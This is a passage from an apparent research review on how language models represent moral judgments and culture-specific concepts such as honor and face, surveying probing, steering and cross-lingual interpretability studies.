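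The team ran 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters on the pairs, ending each phrase once with "is morally" and once with "is". They focused on attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They ran a model on the worse version of a phrase but replaced one head's output with its output on the better version. Then they measured how far the model's prediction moved from words like "wrong" toward words like "acceptable".

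Comparing these effects directly is misleading because the moral prompts produced larger effects in nearly every head. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of 512 heads had significantly larger effects on an earlier set of moral pairs than on descriptive ones. Liga and colleagues therefore divided each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair. For example, a head that contributes 0.04 out of 0.20 on a moral pair and 0.02 out of 0.10 on an etiquette pair has half the effect on the etiquette pair, but its share is 20 percent on both.

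In each model, the ten heads that had looked most moral in the earlier search were tested on the new pairs. With the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence (a ratio of 1.00, with a 97.5 percent confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90, so these heads accounted for a slightly smaller share on the moral pairs.

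The models relied on these heads. In prompts with "morally", replacing the heads' outputs with averages reduced the models' preference for the better version by 23 percent in moral pairs and 28 percent in the other normative pairs. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, an existing set of moral test questions, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37 to 39 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for ten random heads.

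The heads may not be specific to norms. Liga and colleagues added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is at issue, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share was the same on these pairs as on the normative ones, and about a fifth lower on pairs about things, such as harvests. The heads seem to help with judging what is good or bad where people are involved.

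Sparse autoencoder features turned out to be even less moral than the heads. Liga and colleagues had first picked out features that separated moral from neutral prompts, but the moral prompts ended in "morally" and the neutral ones mostly in phrases like "is typically". Swapping the last words showed what one set of 91 features in Llama 3.2 1B responded to:

| Prompt | Ending in "morally" | Ending in a neutral word |
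|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

On average, a neutral phrase with "morally" at the end activated the features far more than a moral phrase without it. In all 14 sparse autoencoders tested, descriptive phrases ending in "morally" produced at least 70 percent of the average activation that moral phrases did. "Ethically" activated the features nearly as much as "morally", and "socially" about half as much. The features also captured little of the difference between the better and worse versions of a phrase, so they are a poor guide to what the models themselves represent.

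This problem doesn't apply directly to the vignette study, which compared moral violations with broken conventions written in the same format. But it is a serious concern for anyone who finds a feature for honor by comparing prompts that contain the word "honor" with prompts that don't.

### A verdict and a kind of standard

The models could still identify which kind of standard applied. Liga and colleagues gave them five example sentences, then had them complete phrases such as "Greeting the host when you arrive at a party is a matter of". The models' preferred completions matched the human raters' choice of standard 81 to 92 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

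The researchers also wrote 23 pairs of phrases that differ only in who bears the consequence, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and without fastening your own. The first is a moral matter and the second mainly a prudential one. A classifier trained on the activations for the main pairs picked out the moral phrase in these pairs 90 percent of the time, so it was not just recognizing topics.

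Information about the standard had a small effect on the verdict. In eight smaller models, the researchers removed a direction associated with moral words or replaced it with the direction for another standard. In seven of them, this weakened the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 percent and affected other pairs less or not at all.

A direction for the verdict, better or worse, had much larger effects. The researchers computed this direction from non-moral normative pairs by subtracting the average activation for the worse versions from the average for the better versions. Adding it made all 14 models judge moral, non-moral and descriptive phrases more favorably. The same calculation on moral pairs gave a similar direction, with cosines of 0.72 to 0.94. A direction for "moral rather than some other standard" made the models more likely to call something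 a moral matter, but it did not specifically affect their judgments of good and bad in moral pairs.

This gives some support to the idea that thick concepts have two components. A model appears to have one general direction for whether something is good or bad and separate information about which kind of standard applies, and researchers can change either without changing the other very much. *Rude* might then be "bad" plus "a matter of manners", and *cruel* might be "bad" plus "a moral matter".

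However, a kind of standard, such as "moral", is far less specific than the description in a thick concept. *Cruel*, *treacherous* and *dishonest* would all be classed as "bad" plus "moral", so most of what distinguishes them must be represented elsewhere. The result also doesn't show that the model treats an act as bad *because* it is cruel, which the two-component analysis requires.

The way the experiment measured answers also made it likely to find a general verdict. Liga and colleagues added up the probabilities of 14 positive words, such as "acceptable", "right" and "good", and subtracted those of 14 negative ones. Nearly all of these words are thin. A head that helped a model choose between "tactful" and "tactless" but had no effect on "good" and "bad" would not have counted. When the models had to choose between two labeled options instead, only about half of them were affected more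 by removing the ten heads than by removing any of 20 random sets.

Examples about honor would also have been hard to include in the dataset. Raters eliminated the 15 pairs in which a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. This was a sensible way to separate morality from etiquette, but an insult to a gentleman involves manners, morals and prudence at once. All the pairs are short English phrases, and none uses a culturally thick term or refers to how a particular society would judge the act.

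A researcher could adapt the method fairly easily by using "honorable" and "dishonorable" as the answer words and writing pairs that differ only in the challenger's rank. If the same ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect, the model would probably be using a general mechanism to produce the verdict on honor. The researcher would still need to find where the model computes that rank matters.

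### When circumstances change the verdict

Moral judgments also depend on who is involved. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how far models take this into account. In their scenarios, someone must choose between following a moral rule and breaking it. For example, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers changed one thing about a scenario at a time, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family.

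In tests of 22 models on 302 scenarios, most changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models that usually followed the rules shifted about as much as those that didn't.

A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts similar in size to the models'. People responded most to relationships (12.2 points), then to emotion (10.5) and least to explicit benefits (8.3), while the models on average responded most to benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original scenarios also didn't necessarily shift as people did. One model, OpenHermes 2.5, matched people's choices on only 35 percent of the original scenarios, but when the researchers added emotional detail, its shifts were closer to people's than most models' were. A test of honor should therefore check whether a model's verdict changes when it should, as well as whether it gets a standard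 case right.

Sauter and Schirmer also found that they could steer this sensitivity in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each kind of change, they subtracted the activation for the original scenario from the activation for the altered one. They then averaged the differences into a vector, giving more weight to scenarios where the change had made the model more likely to break the rule. On 32 new scenarios, adding the vector increased the effect of context, and subtracting it removed or reversed the effect. Steering lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 points.

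Of the directions in these studies, the relational vector comes closest to representing social position. But because of the weighting, it may partly represent a general willingness to break rules. The study also changed only one circumstance at a time, so it can't show how a model combines several.

Paolo's quarrel depends on such a combination, because his opponent's rank reverses how both silence and fighting affect the verdict. Adding a vector for rank just before the model answers would push the verdicts on silence and fighting the same way, so one would be wrong. Adding it at an earlier layer might work, because the model could still combine it with what Paolo did.

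## Whether a moral concept keeps its direction across languages

The moral directions described so far came almost entirely from English text, and Sauter and Schirmer leave for future work whether their steering vectors transfer to other languages. If a model has learned one concept of fairness, it should represent an unfair act in much the same way in English and in Chinese. Honor is a harder case because two languages may not share the concept.

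### Three measures of stability

Researchers can test whether a moral concept keeps its direction across languages in three ways, which can give conflicting results. They can extract a direction separately in each language and compute the cosine similarity between the directions, train a probe in one language and test it in another, or steer a model in one language with a vector from another.

The language of a text changes the activations even when the meaning stays the same. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that steering vectors for whole languages cluster by family, with Spanish close to Portuguese and Russian close to Polish. Suppose that writing in Chinese adds the same vector to every activation. That vector cancels out when we subtract the average of one group of Chinese sentences from the average of another, so it doesn't affect the cosine between the Chinese and English directions. But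 it can make an English probe misclassify Chinese sentences. Say the probe gives 5 to a scene in which a man keeps his honor and 1 to a scene in which he loses it, with a threshold of 3. If Chinese adds 4 to every score, the scenes get 9 and 5, and the probe classifies both as honor kept, although it still ranks them correctly.

A low cosine can also come from having too few examples. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from synthetic stories. When they used only eight stories for each side of a pair, two separate samples gave directions with a cosine of just 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories for each side, it rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. A researcher comparing languages should therefore also compare two samples within each language. If the noise in the samples is independent, she can correct for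 it:

corrected cosine = cosine between languages / √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the within-language cosines, each between directions estimated from two samples of the same language. If both are 0.45 and the cosine between the languages is 0.40, the corrected value is 0.89, so most of the apparent difference is noise.

Steering can transfer better from one language to another than the reverse, a difference that cosine similarity cannot capture because it is symmetric. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that use software tools, reports that in one test of a Qwen model, a Spanish vector had an effect of 87 percentage points in Portuguese, while the Portuguese vector had an effect of only 62 points in Spanish.

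### Seven values in sixteen languages

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, looked for a moral direction in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, German and English. They put verbs into questions such as "Should I [verb]?", machine-translated the questions, and took the axis along which the sentence vectors varied most. In a multilingual model, positions on this axis correlated with people's moral ratings at 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the language. Five single-language models also agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.92), so the agreement did not come only from the languages sharing a model.

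However, Hämmerl and colleagues tuned all the models on versions of the same English dataset, and the ratings came from one study that collected no data specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. The models differed somewhat between languages, but not necessarily in the ways that people's opinions do.

Two years later, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) published the first large study of value directions inside multilingual chat models, *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*. They used Google Translate to translate seven English datasets into 15 other languages. They tested three families of models: Llama 2, trained mostly on English; Qwen, trained mostly on English and Chinese; and BLOOMZ, trained on a more balanced mix of languages. For each value and language, they took the difference between the mean activations for positive and negative examples. They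 measured accuracy as the share of new pairs in which the positive example had the higher projection onto this difference, so guessing would score 50 percent.

The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B at its best layer, averaged over all 16 languages.

| Value | Example of a pair (positive / negative) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | A harmless request / a harmful one | 98.7% |
| Toxicity | Ordinary text / abuse | 90.2% |
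| Deontology | A bus driver should drive safely / should leave passengers behind when late | 82.3% |
| Truthfulness | A true / false answer about which cities are rainy | 79.8% |
| Commonsense morality | Exposing / covering up an employee's fake news | 79.0% |
| Utilitarianism | Getting free milkshakes / buying a cream cheese shake | 67.5% |
| Fairness | A mother doing yardwork / cooking | 66.3% |

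Some of these pairs have little to do with the value they are supposed to represent. A direction that separates free milkshakes from a cream cheese shake probably tracks pleasantness, and abuse is easy to recognize from its vocabulary. The deontology pairs are the closest to honor because they concern what a role requires of someone. Accuracy on these pairs was 97.5 percent in English but 59 percent in Telugu, which is not among the languages listed for Llama 2's training data.

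English and French directions for the same value had average cosines of 0.92 to 0.95 in the three models with about 7 billion parameters. For different values, the cosines between English and French directions were 0.44 to 0.54, almost the same as within English (0.49 to 0.56). So translating into French changed the directions very little, but even directions for quite different values overlapped a good deal. This overlap may partly reflect general approval, because the positive example is usually the one people would prefer.

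The pattern depended on how much text in each language a model was trained on. In BLOOMZ, the directions for Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa were unlike those for the other languages, but those for Tamil and Telugu, which are related, were close to each other. Once Xu and colleagues controlled for the amount of training text, languages with similar grammar or a common ancestor tended to have more similar directions in all three model families.

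A transfer counted as successful only if the direction from one language did at least as well in a second language as the second language's own direction. In Llama 2 7B, about 55 percent of transfers from a higher-accuracy language to a lower-accuracy one succeeded, compared with about 6 percent of transfers the other way. Transfer was more balanced in BLOOMZ. A steering vector from English changed how the Llama 2 models responded to requests in 11 other languages almost as effectively as each language's own vector did.

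Xu and colleagues set cultural differences aside and acknowledge that translating the data overlooks them. They suggest that future researchers could look for these differences where an English direction fails in another language. But the translated examples keep their English labels, so a direction would be scored as wrong wherever it matched Telugu speakers' judgments and the labels did not.

### What later studies of activations found

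Probe transfer works even better in newer models. Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write over two million stories in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. The concepts included honesty and deception, compassion and cruelty, and contrasts from Moral Foundations Theory. In three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers found each concept's direction using four of the languages and tested it on the fifth. For the typical concept, a story that expressed it scored higher than one that expressed its opposite more than 99 percent of the time.

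The two stories in each pair had the same setup and differed mainly in the concept, so this is good evidence that the directions don't depend on one language's vocabulary. But each pair of concepts had a single one-sentence definition for all five languages. If someone added a pair for keeping and losing face, the German and Mandarin stories would illustrate the same definition, whether or not Mandarin readers would recognize it as *lian* or *mianzi*.

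Even when directions are nearly parallel, steering may work in one language and fail in another. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2026) computed the difference between the mean activations for positive and negative words, first in English alone and then in 11 languages together. It used the resulting vectors to steer three small models as they continued neutral sentences such as "He turned on the computer." Steering succeeded if the continuation had the intended sentiment and stayed in the right language. With the vector from all 11 languages, the success rate for Gemma 3 was 94.3 percent in English and 27.2 percent in Sundanese, and for Llama 3.2 it was 65.8 percent in English and 5.9 percent in Sundanese.

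Part of the explanation is the steering vector's length, which cosine similarity ignores. In Gemma, the vector was about 2.5 times as long as a typical activation for Javanese text, so at full strength the model stopped producing coherent Javanese. Steering can therefore fail in Javanese even if the model represents sentiment the same way there as in other languages. Pooling the languages raised Gemma's success rate in Basque from 54.7 to 60.7 percent but lowered Qwen's in Chinese from 53.4 to 48.0 percent.

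The word lists were translated from English, and speakers of the other languages had not re-rated the words for pleasantness. Laurent and colleagues warn that any universality they achieved is "mathematical rather than cultural", and note that Javanese ideas of politeness may differ from English ones.

Politeness is probably the closest concept to face that anyone has compared across many languages in this way. Freenor and Alvarez (2025), in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, had GPT-4.5 write neutral sentences and then negated, conditional and polite versions of them in seven languages, including Japanese, Arabic and Zulu. They represented each change as a movement along the surface of a sphere, learned it in one language, and used it to predict the vectors of changed sentences in another. The cosine between predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.788 for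 negation, 0.780 for conditionals and 0.762 for politeness. The cosines for politeness also varied the most across language pairs.

We would expect this ranking if politeness is more local than negation, but the gap is small. The scores are also higher because a polite sentence already resembles its neutral version. Freenor and Alvarez used models that produce a single vector for a sentence, so their results are not direct evidence about activations in a chat model. They also note that the examples, which GPT-4.5 wrote, may reflect English ideas of politeness.

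A concept without much cultural content can transfer quite precisely. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), a vector for "antonym" taken from English prompts made a model give the Spanish antonym of a Spanish word rather than the English one. Models that each learn only one language can also develop some common structure. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) describes three models, one trained only on English, one only on French and one only on Chinese. After the researchers rotated one model's vectors to fit another's, the match on new sentences was detectable but weak, with an average correlation of 0.115.

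### Judgments differ while reasons converge

A moral concept's direction could be stable across languages even if a model gave different verdicts in each. Several studies have compared these verdicts, using only the models' written answers. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) asked models questions about moral foundations and found that the answers varied with the language, which counts against the idea that models simply apply English norms in every language.

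*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this more thoroughly with 13 models of 2 to 70 billion parameters in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. Two of the four datasets came from English and one from Chinese, and these were translated into the other languages. In the fourth, people had judged dilemmas in their own language, so translation could not explain a difference between languages. The models still matched people's judgments best in English, scoring 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. On the Chinese dataset, the models did slightly better in Russian and English than in Chinese.

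The models' reasons were more alike than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues studied the explanations of Qwen 3.5 27B, the most accurate of the 13 models, and used Llama 3.3 70B to score them for ten ethical theories. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was. They conclude that changing the language changes a model's judgments without giving it the moral outlook of that language's speakers.

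The finding about reasons is weaker than the one about judgments because it comes from a single model's explanations and the ten theories are broad. Two people could both count as utilitarian while disagreeing about what harms a family, and an explanation that weighs a daughter's happiness against her parents' *mianzi* might score as utilitarian in both English and Chinese. A human expert checked 40 of the English and Hindi explanations and mostly agreed with the scoring, but this doesn't show that the categories would detect a local concept.

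Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, asked whether a model's verdicts change because of the language it reads or the language it reasons in. In one of their dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. To separate the effects of reading and reasoning, the researchers gave nine models dilemmas in English and Chinese and told them to reason in either the same language or the other one.

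Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model condemns the person in the dilemma this often:

| | Reasons in English | Reasons in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Reads English | 40% | 33% |
| Reads Chinese | 37% | 29% |

Changing the language of reasoning lowers the rate by 7 points in the first row and 8 in the second, an average of 7.5. Changing the language of the dilemma lowers it by 3 and 4 points, an average of 3.5. The real averages were 7.2 points for the language of reasoning and 3.5 for the language of the dilemma.

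Li and colleagues controlled only the reasoning that the models wrote out, and do not claim to know what happened inside them. Most of the activation studies above took their directions from text that the model was reading. If a model's moral outlook changes mainly while it writes its reasoning in Chinese, researchers should also measure activations during that reasoning. Otherwise they may find a stable direction and miss most of the change.

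Their score for authority varied strangely between the two sets of dilemmas, because the English set was mostly about families and the Chinese set mostly about institutions. They predicted the models' verdicts better after splitting authority into *xiào*, or duty to one's parents, and *zhōng*, or loyalty to an institution. A single "authority" direction could have a high cosine similarity between English and Chinese and still hide this distinction.

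### Features for one language or one script

Sparse autoencoders are another way to look for what is specific to a language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of about two million features searched in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 were each specific to one of 15 languages. Most of these were in the middle and late layers, while features common to nine or more languages were mainly in the early and middle layers. This fits the view that a model converts different languages into a common form and later converts the result back into words.

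But their method could not have found a feature for *mianzi*. It counted a feature only if, in some language, the feature was active on more than 10 percent of the tokens and in at least 98 percent of the texts. Features that common respond to things such as function words and punctuation. A feature that responds only when somebody loses face would be far too rare, so the small number of language-specific features is not evidence that the model lacks local concepts.

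The script may matter more than the language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, rewrote Hindi and other languages in the Latin alphabet and looked for the neurons and features most closely associated with each version. The sets for native and romanized text typically shared less than 30 percent of their combined members, and the romanized sets barely overlapped with the English sets. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the sets much less. The separation persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which understood the romanized text better.

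Verma and colleagues selected these neurons and features because they distinguish languages, so a direction for a moral concept might still persist across scripts. But it would be unwise to assume this, because an English article that mentions *sharaf*, an Arabic word for honor, and an Arabic novel that uses it in Arabic script may activate quite different parts of a model.

Some researchers treat whatever varies between languages as noise. In *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B short descriptions of terms used in organizing conferences, such as "author", in English and in French or Chinese translation. They averaged the features active in both versions and deleted the rest. The correlation between how similar two terms' features were and whether the terms had the same meaning rose from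 0.09 with English alone to 0.39 when French was added and 0.33 when Chinese was added.

This is reasonable for "author", which means much the same across languages, but it isn't clear that the remaining features represent its meaning. In the paper's example, three features remained for "author" in English and Chinese, and their automatic descriptions mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the letter "N". For a concept that differs between societies, the deleted features may include some that matter to its meaning.

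### How far word meanings agree

*Cultural Influences on Word Meanings Revealed through Large-Scale Semantic Alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared about a thousand meanings in 41 languages by checking whether translations of a word had the same semantic neighbors in each language. Words for numbers and family relations matched well, but words for common actions and artifacts matched much less well. Meanings matched more closely between societies with similar cultures.

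*Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure* (Jackson et al., 2019) examines which emotions share a word in 2,474 languages, as when one word covers both grief and regret. These groupings differed considerably between language families, but valence and arousal helped organize them in all of them.

De Deyne, Cabana and colleagues, in *A Cross-linguistic Study into the Contribution of Affective Connotation*, asked speakers of English, Rioplatense Spanish and Mandarin how closely words are related. Valence was one of the main factors organizing the judgments in all three languages. For abstract words, the judgments also reflected culture-specific connotations, which word vectors learned from text only partly captured.

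This may explain why sentiment directions are so similar across languages. People everywhere distinguish pleasant from unpleasant, so a model can learn roughly the same direction from any of their languages. We can't infer that directions for abstract moral words will match as closely, because those words also have the kind of local connotation that the word vectors partly failed to capture. If *honor* and its translations are all strongly positive, their directions could have high cosine similarity for that reason alone.

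### Translating "honor"

The studies of value directions mostly relied on translated examples or on one definition for every language, so they assumed that the concept is the same across languages before measuring whether its direction is. This assumption may do little harm for moral foundations. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, translated about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish, and classifiers recognized the moral foundations in the translations almost as well as in the originals. The translations were weaker for slang and culturally loaded expressions. Even where translation worked well, the results show only that a Polish text can preserve an English speaker's label, and Polish readers might have chosen a different one.

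A translator of "honor" or "face" has to choose between words with different meanings. In a common account of Arabic usage, a family can gain or lose *sharaf* through conduct such as generosity, while its *'ird* depends on the sexual conduct of its women and can be lost but not increased. A host who turns away a guest may therefore lose *sharaf* but not *'ird*. In Chinese, a merchant who cheats a widow loses *lian* but may keep his *mianzi*. If a translation system always renders "honor" as *sharaf* and "face" as *mianzi*, the test set will contain no examples of *'ird* or *lian*, and high accuracy on it will not be evidence about either concept.

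Averaging directions across languages can obscure the local part of each concept. Suppose the directions for *sharaf*, *'ird*, *lian* and *mianzi* each have length 1 and combine the same common part, of length 0.6, with a different local part, of length 0.8, and that all five parts are perpendicular to one another. The average of the four directions keeps the full common part, but its local part has a length of only 0.8/√4 = 0.4. The common part's share of the squared length therefore rises from 36 percent in each original direction to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent, in the average.

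The average still has a cosine of 0.72 with each of the four, so it would look like a good direction for honor in both languages. But suppose the merchant spends the widow's money on a banquet, losing one unit of *lian* and gaining one unit of *mianzi*. His projection on the averaged direction is −0.72 + 0.72 = 0, the same as if nothing had happened.

A fairer test would start with scenes and verdicts from people in each society, with a separate question for each word. Researchers could extract a direction for *lian* from Chinese verdicts and see whether it predicts verdicts about *mianzi*, *sharaf* or honor better than a valence direction does. If it predicted verdicts about all four concepts equally well, it would mostly reflect what they have in common. If it did clearly better on *lian*, the model would have kept something specific to *lian* that the translated tests can't detect.

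Researchers would also have to separate the language from the society. The *'ard* of Stewart's Bedouin is a form of the word *'ird*, but a man there can lose it by abandoning his companions in a fight, so even Arabic speakers don't all use the word the same way. Wilson's Carolinians and British Navy officers belonged to different societies but both wrote in English. Researchers could borrow Li and colleagues' mismatched design and describe a Carolina duel in Chinese and a Chinese banquet in English. Projections onto a direction for honor or face should then depend on whose rules apply to the scene, whatever language it is written in.

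## Directions for cultural values and norms

Several studies have compared directions inside models with what people in different countries accept or value, but nobody appears to have tested a direction for honor or face against the judgments of people in each society.

### An English ethics vector and customs from 75 countries

Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, asked whether the way a model represents right and wrong interferes with its judgment of local customs. They studied base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma families. To find an "ethics vector", they trained a linear probe on 6,658 short scenarios from ETHICS, such as "I held a carwash to raise money for a school event." English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain had labeled the scenarios.

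The researchers then gave the models 1,818 short etiquette stories from NormAd, a collection covering 75 countries. In one, Emily brings flowers to a friend's house and presents them with both hands, which is acceptable in Lebanon. The model had to answer yes or no to whether her behavior was acceptable. For each story, the researchers measured "alignment", their term for the cosine similarity between the model's activation vector and the ethics vector, and compared it with how strongly the model preferred "yes" to "no". Each cell of the table gives the tuned version first and the base version second.

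| Model | Accuracy of ethics vector | Correlation of alignment with "yes", accepted customs | Same, unaccepted customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 82% / 81% | 0.64 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.33 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 81% / 80% | 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 0.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 78% / 77% | 0.70 / 0.50 | 0.60 / 0.22 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 71% / 67% | 0.29 / 0.30 | −0.05 / 0.02 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 68% / 62% | 0.27 / −0.05 | 0.15 / −0.03 |
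| Gemma-2 2B | 62% / 60% | −0.02 / 0.10 | −0.07 / −0.02 |

In the first three models, a story more closely aligned with the ethics vector was more likely to get a "yes", whether or not people in the country accepted the custom. The models therefore tended to reject accepted customs when the story's alignment was low and to approve unaccepted ones when it was high. Both tendencies follow from the same pattern, though Ramezani and Xu treat them as two biases.

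The paper describes Gemma-2 as the exception, but the tuned 9B version shows a weak form of the pattern, and LLaMA-2 7B shows it only for accepted customs. These models also have the least accurate ethics vectors, and always guessing the more common label would be 51 percent accurate. Gemma-2 may therefore look like an exception because its ethics vector is poor, rather than because it judges customs independently of right and wrong.

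Instruction tuning strengthened the pattern in the first three models, although it hardly changed the vector's accuracy. Ramezani and Xu suggest that tuning made the models judge customs more rigidly. Base models may also be worse at answering yes-or-no questions, which would weaken the correlations.

A more serious problem is that the stories don't name the country. Without the information that Emily is in Lebanon, a model can only apply some general idea of good manners, as a human reader would. A second test gives better evidence because its 1,227 multiple-choice questions, taken from CulturalBench, do name the place. When the tuned LLaMA-2 13B got a question wrong, its chosen answer was usually closer to the ethics vector than the correct answer was, by about half a standard deviation. The difference was smaller but also significant in four of the other five tuned models (0.13 to 0.26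 standard deviations). It was significant in only three of the six base models.

Alignment with the ethics vector also varied by region. It was highest for accepted customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia, and lowest for those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. It was also higher for customs from high-income countries than for those from low-income ones. We would expect this of a vector based on the judgments of British and North American English speakers.

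To test whether the vector affects the answers, Ramezani and Xu added it to the activations in the middle layers while the models read the NormAd stories. This raised the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted customs a model recognizes with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. In LLaMA-2 7B, the score rose by 20 percent. But the models also approved more customs that people don't accept, so steering mostly made them say "yes" more often.

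That alone can raise the F1 score. Of the 1,818 customs, 943 are acceptable, so a model that always said "yes" would recognize all of them and be right 51.9 percent of the time:

F1 = 2 × 0.519 × 1 / (0.519 + 1) = 0.683

The base LLaMA-2 7B started at 0.466, so even a gain of 20 points would leave it below a model that ignores the question. The experiment shows that the vector influences approval, but not that steering improves a model's understanding of local customs. It also didn't compare the ethics vector with a valence direction, so the vector may largely be a general approval direction, like the verdict direction that Liga and colleagues found.

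### Why one direction can misjudge a local practice

Ramezani and Xu illustrate the problem with a question about whether Poles smile a lot when they meet. The model's answer is that they smile warmly and keep eye contact, but the correct answer is that they nod politely and avoid prolonged eye contact, which an American might consider cold.

Suppose that the smile has a projection of 3 on the ethics vector **e** and the nod a projection of 1. Suppose also that naming Poland adds the same vector **p** to the activations for both answers. Then the projections become

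smile: 3 + **e · p**  nod: 1 + **e · p**

The smile's score stays 2 points higher in every country unless the model first combines the country with the act. It would have to combine rank with fighting in the same way in Paolo's quarrel.

A model may well do this in its earlier layers. Even so, the ethics vector might not capture the result, because its training scenarios didn't require distinguishing what Poles approve of from what Americans approve of. Ramezani and Xu suggest finding separate ethics vectors for different cultures. If a probe trained on Polish verdicts ranked the nod first on new examples, the model would contain the local verdict, and its mistake would come from not using it. If the probe also failed, the model might lack information about the custom.

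### Steering along survey axes

Other researchers start with values measured by surveys. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) uses the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and draws on questions about God, obedience in children, abortion, national pride and authority. The other runs from survival to self-expression and draws on questions about security, happiness, homosexuality, signing petitions and trust.

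Models often avoid direct questions about their values, so Dang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write dilemmas with two options. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model must support or oppose the change. They used 300 dilemmas to build the steering vectors and 300 to test them. For each axis, they paired each situation with one option and then the other, took the difference in activations, and averaged these differences. None of the texts mentioned a country, so the vectors represent values and not national stereotypes.

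One study steered three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters toward the positions of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam on a map based on survey answers. Adding a vector moved a model along the map and subtracting it moved the model back, but the effect leveled off at higher strengths. Combining the vectors with a prompt that described a typical citizen's survey answers worked best. For India, this reduced Qwen's distance from the survey position from 3.59 to 0.63, while the prompt alone reduced it only to 2.40. Llama's distance fell much less, from 2.45 to 1.86. Merely telling a model that it was a person from the country had a significant effect in only 1 of 12 cases.

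Dang and colleagues chose the steering strength for each country that brought the model closest to that country's position. They chose it using dilemmas outside the test, so the test was fair, but the closeness partly reflects this tuning. With one version of the combined method, steering also lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 60.8 to 53.0 percent in Gemma, from 73.4 to 70.4 in Qwen and from 58.5 to 56.7 in Llama.

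Each vector also moved the models along the axis it was not meant to control, by 0.72 to 0.81 units for every unit along the intended axis. Dang and colleagues call this entanglement and point out that the axes are also correlated across real countries (r = 0.474). But if both axes have the same spread, that correlation means a country one unit higher on one axis is on average only about 0.47 units higher on the other. The models therefore seem to link the axes more closely than people do. This may be because both vectors partly represent a contrast between liberal and conservative answers, since one axis includes a question about abortion and the other a question about homosexuality.

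The effect of a direction also varied with the social setting, even for these broad values. With the vectors alone, Gemma's entanglement ratio was 0.56 for dilemmas about family and 0.88 for those about work. Adding the prompt reduced Llama's overall ratio from 0.72 to 0.53, but its ratio for work dilemmas stayed above 0.8.

### A fixed vector for each country

A steering vector can also represent a whole country. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) compared such vectors with their own method, DISCA, which adjusts a model's answer to each scenario. They used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must spare one of two groups, such as the young or the old, or the larger group or the smaller. Millions of people had answered similar dilemmas in the Moral Machine experiment. For each country, the researchers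 calculated how often the model spared one side on each of six attributes, then computed the distance between these six rates and those of people in that country.

They built each country's steering vector by contrasting prompts to answer as someone from that country who holds a typical value with prompts to answer as someone who holds the opposite value. They added the vector at one layer of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and used the same strength for every scenario.

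DISCA adjusts the model's answers, not its activations. It asks the model to answer as a young, a middle-aged and an older person from a given country and as a typical citizen, with profiles based on the World Values Survey. It then averages the four answers and makes a small correction, which it limits when repeated calculations disagree. After the first 50 scenarios, it also pulls each answer toward a running average of its earlier answers for that country.

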